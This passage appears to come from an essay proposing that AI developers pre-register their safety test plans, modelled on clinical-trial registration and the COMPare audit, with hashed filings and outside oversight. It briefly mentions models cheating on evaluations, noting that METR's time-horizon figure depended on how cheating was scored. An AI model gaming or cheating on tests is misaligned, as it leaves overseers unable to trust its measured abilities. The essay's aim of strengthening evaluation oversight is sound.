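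A clinical trial usually has one main question that researchers can fix years ahead, while a good AI tester has to improvise when a model does something unexpected. A rule against new outcomes would discourage the kind of testing that finds unlisted hazards. COMPare could detect outcomes that researchers had registered and then dropped, or added later, but it couldn't detect a side effect that nobody had planned to measure. Such a side effect is the closest medical equivalent of a hazard that was always out of scope.

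### Registering AI test plans in advance

An AI developer could register its test plan before it has any results for a model. It would list the risks in scope and explain why it left others out. It would also specify which versions it will test, with which tools and how many runs, how it will score refusals and cheating, and which result would make it act. The developer could change the plan later, but it would have to date and explain each change and state which results it had already seen.

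This would help most with the second step of the check and with the question of what a developer had reason to know. If OpenAI dropped a risk from its plan in May, an auditor could see whether an alarming result had arrived in April. Registration would also settle in advance some choices that evaluators could otherwise make later to suit themselves. For example, METR's time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how METR scored cheating. METR already had a standard rule and published the alternatives, but a less scrupulous evaluator without a registered rule could pick the figure it preferred.

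The plan doesn't have to be public at first. A developer could publish a cryptographic hash of it, a short string computed from the file that would change if anyone altered a single word. When the developer later released the plan, readers could use the hash to confirm that it was the original. Delaying the release would keep test questions out of models' training data and hide gaps from attackers until then. With a hash alone, a developer could file several plans and reveal only the one that its model passed, so a regulator or other outside body should hold the full plan and record how many the developer has filed.

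Choosing when to register a test is harder for AI developers than for medical researchers. A clinical trial can be registered before the first patient enrolls, but developers test checkpoints throughout training, and a company could run a test privately before promising to run it. A standing plan filed before training starts and an automatic log of every test run would make hiding an earlier run more difficult. For open-ended red-teaming, the developer could register the hours, access and staff without predicting the findings.

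Registration would not help detect a hazard that the plan leaves out, so a developer could follow a narrow plan perfectly and still miss the most serious danger. It might even file a narrower plan than it would otherwise have used, to have fewer promises to break. The outside body should therefore compare the plan with an independent list of hazards when the developer files it, while there is still time to add a test.

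COMPare's results also suggest that a register achieves little if nobody has to compare it with the published report. The comparison doesn't take long. Goldacre and colleagues needed one to seven hours per trial, and a long system card would probably take days. Whether the people doing the comparison can publish a discrepancy matters more. None of the twelve frameworks that Stelling and colleagues assessed committed the company to letting outside evaluators report without interference. Anthropic has since given METR that freedom within narrow limits, so the two could try registration on a single category of risk before anyone makes it compulsory.
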